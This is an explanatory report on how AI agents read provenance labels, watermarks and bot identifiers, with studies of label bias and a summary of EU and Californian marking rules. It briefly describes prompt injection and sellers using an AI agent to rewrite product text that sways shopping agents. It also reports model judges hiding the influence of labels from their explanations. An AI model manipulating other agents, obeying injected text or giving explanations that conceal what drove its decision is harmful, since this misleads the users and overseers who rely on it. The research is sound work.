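# Designing AI transparency signals for machine readers

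## What is a transparency signal, and who reads it?

A transparency signal is any mark or record that shows a reader where content came from, whether AI made it, or who is acting. Examples include a "made with AI" caption and the name a program gives when requesting a page from a website. The rules a website posts for automated visitors belong in the same category, because visitors have to find and read them, and the site can enforce them against a visitor only if it can identify that visitor. Several governments now require some of these signals by law.

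Most designers of content labels had human readers in mind, such as someone who sees a badge on a photograph and thinks twice before sharing it. Today the reader may instead be an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to take actions such as browsing, buying or sending messages. A *machine reader* is an AI model or agent that takes in a signal and acts on it. Ordinary software that checks a signature and returns "valid" or "invalid" is not a machine reader, because it does not decide what to do next.

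### What a signal describes, and what backs it

Signals can describe a piece of content, an actor or the rules of a site. They also differ in what backs them, which determines how hard they are to fake.

| | Bare statement | Digital signature | Hidden pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Content** | A caption reading "made with AI" | A Content Credential on a photograph | The SynthID watermark in a picture from a Google model |
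| **An actor** | The name a bot sends with each web request | A web request signed under Web Bot Auth | No common example |
| **A site's rules** | A robots.txt file | No common example | No common example |

A bare statement is easy to fake. Anyone can type or delete a caption. Anyone can also change the Exif and IPTC fields that cameras and photo software write into image files, as Young, Vaughan and colleagues point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft study of ways to tell real media from synthetic. A bot gives its name in the User-Agent header, a line of text in each web request. OpenAI's page-fetching program uses the name ChatGPT-User and Anthropic's uses Claude-User, but Chen, Canini and colleagues found in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) that xAI's program sends the text of an ordinary Mac browser. Websites use a robots.txt file to tell automated visitors what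 they may fetch. Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, calls the file "effectively a 'keep out' sign". Bare statements are still useful when people have little reason to lie, as is usually the case when someone labels their own picture as AI-made.

Both signed examples come from recent standards work. A Content Credential is a signed record of a file's provenance, meaning who or what made it, what it was made from, and what changed along the way. Its format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard that lets automated clients sign their web requests.

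People often call all of this "AI watermarking". In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) use the term only for methods that embed a detectable pattern in the content. They distinguish these methods from metadata tags and from detectors that examine finished content and estimate whether AI made it. A detector's estimate is not a transparency signal, because nobody placed a mark for the detector to find. A fingerprint is not a transparency signal either. It is a short code that software computes from a picture or recording and looks up in a database of known items.

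### Signatures, certificates and trust lists

Suppose a news agency wants readers to be able to tell that a photograph came from it. The agency creates a pair of keys, which are two very large, mathematically linked numbers. It keeps one secret and publishes the other. To sign the photograph, its software computes a short code from the file, called a hash, which would be quite different if even one pixel changed. The software then combines the hash with the secret key to produce the signature. A reader's software computes the hash again from the file it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that hash. The test fails if someone has altered the file or signed it with a different key.

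The signature shows only that the holder of some key signed the file. To identify the holder, the reader needs a certificate, a small file stating that this public key belongs to this news agency. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, signs the certificate with its own key. Anyone can set up as a certificate authority, so the checking program also needs a trust list of the authorities whose signers it accepts. The program tests the signature, then the certificate, then looks for the certificate's issuer on its list. It should also check that the certificate had not expired when the file was signed and that the issuer has not withdrawn it.

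Two programs can therefore disagree about the same untouched file. If only one has the issuer on its list, only that one will report a known signer, even though the mathematics gives the same result in both. Young and colleagues want the list's keepers to revise it regularly as security incidents come to light, and they want certificates to reflect how well the signing device or program protects its key. C2PA began to define and enforce such security levels with version 2.3 of its standard.

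A valid signature shows that the data has not changed since signing and that someone with the secret key signed it. It does not show whether the signer was honest or had stolen the key. Young and colleagues write that "validated provenance data is not proof that the content is true". For example, a camera's signature on a photograph of a flooded street can show that nobody has edited the file, but not that the street is in the town named in the caption. A missing signature proves even less, because many genuine photographs were never signed.

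### Watermarks and their detectors

A watermark needs two programs. An encoder makes changes to the content that are too small for people to notice, and a decoder or detector checks for those changes later. In Google DeepMind's SynthID for images, one neural network adjusts pixel values across the whole image, and a second network, trained together with the first, estimates whether the pattern is there. Because the pattern is in the pixels, it can survive a screenshot or a change of file format, which would strip out a signed record.

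Text has no pixels to adjust, so SynthID marks it while the language model is writing. At each step the model has several plausible next words. SynthID uses a secret key to give each candidate a random-looking score and makes high-scoring words more likely to be chosen. A detector with the same key computes the scores for a finished passage. Marked text has a higher average score than ordinary text, and the difference is clearer in longer passages. The mark depends on word choice, so paraphrasing can weaken it. Young and colleagues note that every text watermark has this vulnerability and that detection gets worse on short passages.

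A detector's result is therefore statistical, while a signature check's is exact. A positive result is good evidence that a particular company's model produced or altered the content, but a negative result doesn't rule out that another company's model made it or that someone removed the mark.

The other big difference between watermarks and signatures is who can check them. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but a watermark's owner decides who gets the detector. Young and colleagues distinguish private watermarks, which only a small group such as a company's own staff can check, from restricted ones with licensed detectors and public ones with open detectors. Attackers can use an open detector's answers to refine their attempts, so the study recommends adding safeguards before opening one to everyone. Watermarks and signatures can also work together. The watermark may carry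 an identification number that leads to a stored copy of a signed record, so that software can recover the record after someone has stripped it from the file.

### What reaches the model

A person sees a web page as the browser draws it, but an agent may get something quite different, depending on its tools. Some agents operate a real browser, which runs the page's scripts and passes the model a screenshot, a text outline of the page, or both. Many others use a fetch tool, a program that downloads the page, converts it to text and passes the result to the model.

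Chen and colleagues tested which parts of a page reach a model by the second route. Between September and November 2026, they put unguessable codes in different parts of test pages on their own servers, then asked the search services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to report the codes. All three returned every code in the page's plain text, but none returned a code that appeared only after a script ran. More surprisingly, none returned codes written unscrambled inside a script block, including a block of JSON-LD, a format that sites use to describe their pages to search engines and other software. The researchers infer from these answers that the fetch tools probably delete script blocks before passing the page to the model.

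This is a problem for transparency signals, because such an agent never receives a badge that a platform's script draws next to a picture. It doesn't receive JSON-LD either, where a web developer might well put a label meant for machines. Chen and colleagues found JSON-LD on about 40% of the popular homepages they checked.

Besides a label's position on the page, the declared file type, the page's length and stored copies can affect whether an AI service reads the label. OpenAI's service refused a document when the server declared it as Markdown, XML or CSV, but read the same bytes when the server declared them as HTML. xAI's service read only the first half megabyte of a long page. The services also keep copies of pages. After the researchers changed a page, Anthropic's and xAI's services kept answering from the old version for a day or more, so a label added today may be missing from tomorrow's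 answers.

Pictures lose information at a different point, when software prepares the file for a vision model. An image file holds pixels and metadata, such as a Content Credential. The software decodes the file into a grid of pixel values, usually resizes it, and turns small patches of it into the numbers that the model works on. This process doesn't use the metadata, which reaches the model only if a developer has added a tool that reads it and passes the result along as text. Some services may well include such a tool. Chen and colleagues tested documents rather than pictures.

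A watermark does enter the model along with the pixels, but the model has no key or detector, so it can't interpret the pattern. A vision model can read visible lettering in the image unaided. An agent that works from screenshots can likewise see a badge on the screen, but if the details open only on a click, it sees just the icon until it clicks.

### How much reading agents do

Estimates of machine reading range from less than one per cent of web visitors to more than half of web requests. The companies that produce these estimates count different things.

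The best-known growth figure is for page fetches that users trigger. Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) distinguishes bots that gather training data, bots that feed AI search, and "user action" bots, which visit a page as part of a task a user has directed. Cloudflare gives two figures for the growth of user-action traffic in 2025, "over 15x" in a headline and more than 21-fold from January to early December in the text below it. This traffic grew from a small base. It was the smallest of the three kinds in January, and training crawls at their peak were 32 times as large. AI bots of all kinds, excluding Google's main crawler, made an average of 4.2% of requests for web pages over the year.

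A rival network, Fastly (2025), found that crawlers made up almost 80% of AI bot traffic between mid-April and mid-July 2025. The remaining fifth or so came from "fetchers", its word for bots that respond to a user's action. Fetchers make up a far smaller share of all traffic. Fastly's *AI, Bots, and the Agentic Future of the Web* (2026) reports that bots sent 49% of all requests on its network in January 2026, but "wanted" bots, roughly those whose identity Fastly could verify, sent only about 1%, and AI accounted for 8% of that. Verified AI bots thus sent less than 0.1% of all requests. Cloudflare's figure of 4.2% is higher partly because Cloudflare counted only requests for pages, while Fastly counted every kind of request and put unverifiable bots in another category.

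In June 2026 Cloudflare announced that bots had overtaken people and now made 57.5% of webpage requests, as Osmonbekov reports in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026). The figure covers bots of every kind, including search crawlers and scrapers, and in December 2025 non-AI bots were still sending 44% of page requests on the same network. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) is therefore misleading when it presents bots overtaking people as a threshold for "agent traffic". Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, called the classification "a bit messy", according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026).

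Agents that operate a real browser are much rarer. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted 9.8 million visitors over 30 days and found that 0.2% were AI assistants browsing for a person. The sample comes from a young detection service with a few dozen customers, so the exact share deserves little weight, but it is the most direct count of agents that can see a page as a person does. These agents are also growing fast. The security firm HUMAN reported a rise of 7,851% in a year for agents that click links and fill in forms, though Osmonbekov, who cites the figure, doesn't give the starting level. In HUMAN's October 2026 data, which Rijo describes in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (2026), 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages, and 89% of all agent requests came from Meta's and OpenAI's agents.

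Even a perfect count of requests would be a poor measure of how often AI systems read a page. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's fetcher typically sends six requests for a single question. Because it presents itself as an ordinary browser, a count that relies on declared names will miss all six. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also each reuse a page fetched for one customer to answer another customer's question, so a single logged visit can contribute to any number of answers.

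## What changes when the reader is a machine?

Most of what researchers know about AI labels comes from experiments on people. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. For about half, the page ended with the line "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and an icon reading "AI". The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.096 on a four-point scale. It had no measurable effect on support for the policy or on worry about online misinformation. These effects are small but credible, because the participants were a random sample of the population, whereas earlier studies had mostly relied on volunteers.

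Other results for people are mixed. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI label did not significantly change perceived accuracy. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an overly agreeable AI system with 2,610 people. A basic AI disclosure did no better than no label. An explicit warning about the flattery lowered people's trust in the system but had little effect on how much they followed its advice.

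*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) sets out one theory of AI disclosure labels, in which a label gives readers a category, such as "machine-made", and they apply what they already believe about that category before they look closely at the item. Language models do much the same, even though several assumptions behind labels designed for people don't hold for them.

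### Labels designed for human attention

Designers keep labels short because people skim, and extra detail can backfire. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on crediting AI in social media feeds, describes a study in which more detailed disclosures on news stories made people check sources more but trust and subscribe less, even though they preferred the detail. This problem largely disappears with a machine reader, because a model can read a signed record of several pages and call a program to check the signature, and it can do this for every item.

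A machine that reads everything can still weigh it unevenly. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop with eight products in two rows of four, and shuffled the products' positions, prices, ratings and tags. Three shopping agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all favoured the top row. GPT-4.1 also favoured the left-hand column, Claude the two middle ones and Gemini the right-hand side. Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference. Position still mattered when the agents received the products as a plain list of data, with no page layout or pictures, so the cause can't be how they view a screen.

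*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* cites work showing that a label's wording, placement and visual form all affect how people interpret it. An agent that reads a page through a fetch tool gets little of the placement and none of the visual form. An icon reaches the agent only as whatever text the page supplies in its place, so the wording has to convey the label's whole meaning.

Many people who see an AI label have also never seen one before. When Wang and colleagues surveyed people in mid-2024, 53% had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. The label's accuracy penalty was 0.160 points smaller for the half of the sample who read a short explanation of the technology before the article. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they now think part of the penalty came from unfamiliarity. People will presumably get used to AI labels over the years, but a model's response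 to a label comes from its training and can change as soon as the developer replaces the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference in the mock shop switched from the bottom row to the top when Google moved the model from a preview to the official release.

A machine also acts sooner after reading. The British readers rated the article lower but kept their views on the policy, whereas a shopping agent reads the tags and fills the basket in a single step. In the mock shop, all else being equal, a "Sponsored" tag made a product less likely to be bought and an "Overall Pick" tag made it more likely.

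The assumption that readers can tell a label from an order fails most seriously. A model receives the label, the content around it and its user's instructions as one stream of text. An attacker can exploit this with prompt injection, which is text placed in content so that a model treats it as an instruction. Much milder text can also mislead a model. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, gave models 96 maps and asked them to reach the location with the highest reward. Even with every path and reward visible, adding a misleading route cut Command A's successes from 136 to 100 out of 192 attempts, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 153 to 127. A third model mostly ran out of room to answer, so little can be concluded from its scores. But on maps where the wrong route and the right one began the same way, Command A and GPT-4.1-mini both did about 7 percentage points better with the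 misleading route added.

Sellers can use the same weakness without giving any instruction. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI agent rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the shopping agents. One rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the trials.

### The same labels shown to people and models

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) gave the same texts and authorship labels to 556 people and 13 models. The texts came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. For 30 of the styles, the researchers paired an English translation of Queneau's version with GPT-4's version and asked which passage fitted the style better. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels and a third saw the labels swapped.

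| Labels shown | People choosing the GPT-4 passage | Models choosing the GPT-4 passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3, or 2.5 times as much. All 13 models showed a larger effect than people did, with the smallest in Llama 4 Maverick and the largest in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

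The original labels were uneven, since one named a celebrated author and the other a chatbot. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on models with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with a label crediting "an award-winning AI". The bias was about as large each time. They didn't repeat the test on people, so the 2.5-fold ratio still comes from the uneven labels. In a second study, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and the labels shifted choices by 25.8 points, which rules out a quirk of GPT-4's prose as the cause.

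One of the exercises bans the letter "e", a rule that anyone can check. The translation of Queneau follows it, and GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs when it was labelled correctly and in 23 of 36 when the label credited a human. People chose it less often when it was credited to a human, 6 times out of 33 compared with 12 out of 31. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people kept applying the rule, while models gave the mistakes less weight when the label credited a human. Models are bad at counting letters, so an agent with a letter-counting tool might well have done better.

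The models' explanations changed along with their choices. Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model discussed the same two passages under correct and swapped labels. The model switched its choice in about a third of the pairs, and when it did, it nearly always reversed at least one of its arguments to fit. For example, models praised the heavy phonetic spelling in Queneau's Cockney exercise as authentic when the labels were correct, but Claude Sonnet 4 called the same passage "nearly incomprehensible" when they were swapped.

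Haverals and Martin suspect that models pick up the bias from human writing and from training on human preferences, but they didn't test this. They ran the first study between April and June 2025, and all the models it tested are now old.

### How AI reviewers treat AI-use statements

Newer models responded more mildly in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), by Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues. The machine-learning conference ICLR now requires every paper to include a section on how its authors used AI. The researchers took 150 papers submitted for 2027 and changed only that section, using nine different statements. These ranged from no AI use, to help with writing, code or research, to an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments, to an AI that did everything. Three of the nine repeated the agent statement but named ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Six AI reviewers then rated the papers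 from 0 to 10. Five are language models, and the sixth, Jev, returns a probability for each possible rating.

Statements about writing, coding or research help made no significant difference to any reviewer's ratings. The average change from the no-AI version was never worse than −0.07. The other two levels did lower ratings:

| Reviewer | AI agent, rating only | AI agent, after writing a review | AI did everything, rating only | AI did everything, after writing a review |
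|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.11 | n/a | −2.42 | n/a |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

In the two agent columns, only the penalties from Jev, Sonnet and Argon are statistically significant. Every reviewer significantly marked down papers done entirely by AI. Naming ChatGPT as the agent brought significant penalties from Haiku and Flash too.

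The row for Gemini 3.8 Flash is the most striking. The model took more than four points off a paper done entirely by AI when asked only for a rating, but half a point when asked to write a review first. The label, paper and model were the same, so a designer who wants to predict a label's effect also needs to know what the reader has been asked to produce.

A penalty of a few tenths of a point can still get a paper rejected. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers by one AI reviewer's ratings, then had one accepted paper at a time disclose that an agent had done the research. Where the rating penalty was significant, the rejection rate for these papers was 8 to 18 percentage points higher with the disclosure than with a second review alone. When Jev's possible ratings were averaged by their probability to give a finer scale, the increase was 77 points,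 because many papers were just above the cutoff and a small drop put them below it.

A reviewer might have good reason to doubt experiments that an AI planned and ran. Leysen and colleagues reply that doubt should lead to a closer look at the work, whereas these reviewers lowered their ratings without checking any code or data. They suggest that conferences keep requiring the statement but consider hiding it from the AI reviewer. Hiding it seems sensible for judging quality, but it wouldn't suit an agent that needs to find out where something came from.

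The study used one wording for each level. Of the statements disclosing AI use, only the one saying AI did everything left out that the authors took responsibility for the content, so some of the largest penalties may be a response to that omission. The study also had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would have been harsher.

These results may differ from the literary ones for several reasons besides newer models. A reviewer that reads a whole paper has much more information than the label alone, and it rates each paper separately instead of choosing between two passages with opposite labels.

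### Labels that name the reader as the author

Some labels have no everyday equivalent for human readers. Developers often have a model check its own work or another model's, and may tell it in the prompt which it is checking. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested how this information affects the score. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients, such as an event or a setting, from a list of 200, then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale. The selections contained no prose, so the judges had no writing style to recognise.

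All ten models scored selections higher when the label read "your own selection" than when it credited "another language model", with averages of about 4.9 and 4.5. The selection's actual source changed the average by at most 0.02. Without labels, the models' apparent preference for their own work disappeared once the researchers controlled for selection quality and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

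Satla and Nagaraj found a smaller effect for answers to questions. Across 40 model versions, the same answer scored about 0.105 points higher on a seven-point reliability scale when the prompt labeled it as the model's own rather than another model's. When asked to correct wrong answers, all 34 versions tested corrected every one under both labels. Because there were no failures, the test could not show a difference between the labels, so it is limited evidence that labels don't affect correction.

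A second test on 60 public reasoning questions left more room for error. In the main group of 18 versions, ratings again rose by about 0.1 under the "own" label, but accuracy in correcting wrong answers differed by 0.11 percentage points, well within chance. Accuracy was 1.43 points lower under the "own" label than with no stated author, a difference only just distinguishable from zero.

The pattern resembles that in the British survey, where the label changed a rating but not firmer judgements. A correct answer probably gives a model something besides the label to rely on, but the choice of story ingredients does not. A tenth of a point may not matter in a system that only corrects errors, but it could in one that ranks close candidates or accepts everything above a threshold.

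### Old problems and new ones

Models, like the people in studies cited by Leysen and colleagues, tend to rate work lower when it discloses more AI use. Authors therefore have a reason to understate what the AI did, and many seem to. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate that, for each journal paper in early 2025 that disclosed using AI, roughly 40 showed statistical signs of it.

Machine readers, like people, can't tell from a label of origin whether content is true. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, argue that such labels reduce a mixed creative process to a misleading yes or no, reveal nothing about accuracy and encourage misplaced trust in unmarked content. Some evidence from people supports the last point. *Unspectacular Feed* cites a study in which labels on AI-made images left people more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images.

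In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six older models to choose between two answers with different source labels. The models preferred answers from an "expert", then a "human", then an "LLM", and ranked "unknown" last. But an explicit "unknown" isn't the same as a missing label, and Chae and colleagues found that the label "another language model" lowered scores compared with no label. An agent might therefore trust unlabelled content more than content labelled as AI-generated, as people do, but distrust content whose record lists its origin as unknown.

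A newer problem is that a company may look for such biases in a model's written explanations and won't find them there. The judges in the study by Marioriyad and colleagues mentioned the source label in roughly 2% of their explanations at most, and usually in none. Dates had an even larger hidden effect. Claude 3 Haiku chose the first of two creative texts 71 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950 than when the dates were swapped, and never mentioned the date. People may be no better at explaining their choices, but few organisations would audit a human reader by explanations alone. To check a model reliably, a company has to show it the same content with different labels and compare its decisions.

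Scale also changes. Human readers disagree, so their biases partly cancel out. But one model may read for millions of users, and all 13 models in the first literary study were biased in the same direction.

### A proposal for labels that agents can read

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a page format for machine readers. The format has not been tested in deployment. Bandara and colleagues object that an agent fetching a page today has no standard way to learn whether an expert, a content farm or a person working with an AI wrote it. Under their plan, the same web address would return ordinary HTML to a browser and an Agent Text Markup Language (ATML) file to an agent.

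An ATML file begins with plain fields naming who wrote the text (a human, an agent or both), who commissioned it and which sources it derives from. Another field gives the level of human supervision:

- Level 0 is AI text that no person reviewed.
- Level 1 is AI text that a person edited.
- Level 2 is a human author's work with help from AI tools.
- Level 3 is text made without AI.

Terms of access and price come next, followed by the text without layout. Bandara and colleagues want agents to give more weight to pages at higher levels and to avoid using Level 0 pages as primary sources for factual claims.

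A signature in an extended version of the C2PA format would cover the publisher's identity, the supervision level and a hash of the text. It would also link to the signed records of the sources. An agent could follow these links backwards and discount a claim if every source behind it was AI-written. The researchers worry most about "epistemic recursion", their name for AI systems writing from other AI systems' output until the web drifts away from anything a person has checked. Separate experiments would have to test whether agents use such chains well.

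ATML fixes some weaknesses of labels designed for people. Its fields are text, so nothing depends on an icon, and its four levels convey more than a yes or no. However, it may not always reach a machine reader, because it uses XML syntax and OpenAI's service refused XML files in tests by Chen and colleagues.

The supervision levels are harder to defend. They rank pages by how much a person was involved, not by accuracy. A page written by a careless person would outrank a well-sourced AI summary that an expert had corrected. The literary experiment also suggests that models already overvalue text labeled "human", and ATML would formalize that bias.

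It would also reward publishers for claiming a higher level than they had earned. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that a signature can't stop a publisher from lying about supervision. It would make the lie traceable, and the publisher could lose its signing key if someone found a pattern of false claims. But finding such a pattern would take evidence of how the text was made, and an ATML file contains only the publisher's own account.

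## What must be marked, and can any machine read the marks?

Publishers can ignore ATML, but companies that offer generative AI in the European Union must mark what their systems produce. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required this since 2 August 2026.

The article divides the duties between providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, and deployers, which use those systems professionally. Suppose an advertising agency uses a company's image generator to make a realistic picture of a celebrity. The company must ensure the picture has a mark that software can find, and the agency must tell viewers that AI made it. Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

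The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a machine-readable mark as one that software can "easily identify, recognise and extract" without human help. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The Commission reads the law as also requiring the provider to make a detector available, with results that people can understand. It lists the beneficiaries as the people who see the content, regulators, journalists, researchers, online platforms, search engines and others. It doesn't mention AI agents as readers.

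Much AI output needs no mark. The Commission exempts grammar correction, translation, source code and very short outputs such as image captions and alt text (the description of a picture that a web page supplies for people who can't see it). An agent that reads pages as text may receive nothing of a picture except its caption or alt text. Private individuals don't have to label the deep fakes they post, although the generator they used must still mark them. Platforms that only pass on other people's content have no duty under Article 50 to preserve marks, though the Commission strongly encourages them to. An agent that finds no mark therefore can't conclude that a person made the content.

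Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add marks, so the transition period has only just ended. It applied only to marking and detection, so deployers still had to start labelling in August, and chatbots had to start telling people they were AI. Pictures and recordings from before August need no mark. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

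### When agents must disclose themselves

Article 50 also requires providers to design their systems so that people know when they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission applies this to agents that make bookings, manage correspondence, negotiate contracts or buy things. It wants these agents to disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for, though the article mentions only the first disclosure.

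The Commission excludes calls between AI systems from the duty if their output isn't meant to reach a person. It separately exempts agent-to-agent messages from marking as long as no person sees them. Web requests and browser actions need no mark either. Article 50 therefore doesn't require a shopping agent to reveal itself to a shop's sales agent, and it doesn't help a website tell an agent from a person's browser.

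An agent often can't know who will read its message. An email to a hotel may reach a receptionist or another agent. When providers can't tell in advance, the Commission wants them to design the agent to disclose that it is an AI whenever it is reasonably likely to reach a person, including someone acting for a company. The hotel's agent will receive the disclosure too, although the rule is meant to benefit the receptionist.

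The exemption for agent-to-agent messages can also make another part of the guidelines harder to follow. The Commission wants an agent to remind its users that it is an AI at key steps, including when it relies on another AI system's output. To do this reliably, the agent has to know that the output came from an AI, and an exempt message may not include that information.

People have to be able to perceive the disclosure, so a hidden mark can't satisfy the duty to inform them. The Commission suggests, but doesn't require, that agents also identify themselves in a way that software can verify. Its example is an electronic attestation of the agent's identity and permissions, held in an EU Digital Identity Wallet or in the proposed version for businesses.

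### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 50 says little about how to mark content. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out methods for doing so. The European Commission published the Code on 10 June 2026 and later judged it adequate, so companies that sign and follow it have a recognised way to show that they comply with the article. Companies that haven't signed must show this by other means. As of 18 November, the Commission listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI.

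For pictures, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs, the Code generally requires both an invisible watermark and digitally signed metadata stating that AI made or altered the content. The Code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC, a standards body for the news media, considers C2PA the only technology that fits the description.

Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, has nowhere to hold metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Text of fewer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs no mark, which exempts many product reviews and online comments.

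Signatories must also provide a free detector for each kind of mark, as a published specification, a downloadable program or an online service. Detectors for content that the public may see must be open to the public. The Code makes an exception for detectors of watermarks in free-form text, because they are less reliable and could mislead people. Until better ones become standard, signatories may limit these detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers.

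Other provisions on detectors could affect agents more than people. Signatories with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if their detector is expensive to run, and the Code encourages limits on how fast anyone can send requests. An agent that checks every picture on every page might notice these limits, though a person who checks an occasional photograph won't. However, signatories must let users download a signed copy of a detection result, with a hash of the content, the detector's address and the time. In principle, an agent with no access to the detector could check the signature on a result somebody else obtained, but the Code doesn't require websites to publish such results.

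Each company's watermark currently needs its own detector. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to reduce this problem. Under the Code, they can adopt a standard way to query one another's detectors, add a public signpost to the content that shows which detector to use, or build a shared detector. Any of these would save an agent from trying one company's detector after another.

It will be harder to find out how good the detectors are. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) points out that no widely accepted benchmarks exist yet, so providers will at first rely on their own tests. A developer choosing detectors for an agent will therefore struggle to compare their error rates.

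### California's law

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, took effect on the same day as Article 50, after an amendment, AB 853, postponed it from January 2026. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users, and it covers pictures, video and audio but not text. These companies must embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation, and must offer users a visible label. They must also provide a free public detector that other software can call, so an agent could use it. Under AB 853, large online platforms must look for standard provenance data and show it to users from 1 January 2027. Makers of cameras and other recording devices have until 2028 to offer a way to embed it.

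### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft embed

Before these laws, AI companies had little commercial reason to mark text. Fábrega and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI left watermarks out of ChatGPT in 2024 partly because they might reduce its use. In October 2026 the company announced that it was extending its marking to text in the EU to comply with the AI Act.

OpenAI is further along in marking images and audio. According to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company has attached Content Credentials to images since 2024. In May 2026 it began adding Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, and in July it began adding SynthID to audio. Anyone can upload an image or a supported audio file to OpenAI's public checker, which looks for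 both kinds of mark but recognises only OpenAI's own content. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive. Developers can build the same check into their own software through OpenAI's Content Provenance API.

OpenAI's text watermark may be off by default in the many products built on its API. Vappingo, an editing service, reports that the watermark is rolling out for ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, while API customers anywhere can opt in.

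Anthropic went further with text. Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 watermark their text from the start, and Anthropic has been adding watermarks to older models. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 supported models. For six of the older ones, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings for how the model picks words. The watermark applies worldwide, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users can't turn it off.

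Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID for text, so it works only where Claude has several suitable next words to choose from. It can't mark text where only one continuation is right, as after "2 + 2 =", according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The mark is therefore weaker in factual passages and computer code than in other writing. This is a drawback for agents, because people often send them to look up facts.

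A positive result shows that Claude probably processed the text, but Claude may only have translated someone else's work. Anthropic watermarks translations even though the Commission exempts them from marking. Claude attaches a Content Credential to files such as PNG and JPEG images.

Microsoft 365 marks text in three ways, which Microsoft (2026) describes as layers that reinforce each other:

- A Content Credential records that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, created a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file. It may not survive editing, because C2PA doesn't yet support the way several people work on an Office document.
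- The Office provenance marker is an identification code inside the file, and it stays there through editing in Microsoft 365. It shows that someone made or edited the file with an AI-enabled Office product, but not which parts AI wrote.
- The watermark comes from the model that generated the text, and software needs that model provider's detector to find it.

The layer that best survives ordinary office work therefore provides the least specific information. After colleagues edit a report, a program may be able to detect only that AI helped with something in it.

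### Which of these marks an agent can read

All these marks count as machine-readable, but an agent needs different things to read each one.

| Mark | What an agent needs | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Content Credential | The original file and a program that checks C2PA records | Anyone |
| SynthID in OpenAI's images and audio | OpenAI's public checker or API | The public and developers |
| Watermark in Claude's text | Anthropic's detector | Eligible organisations and selected companies |
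| Office provenance marker | The original file and software that recognises Microsoft's code | Anyone who knows the code |

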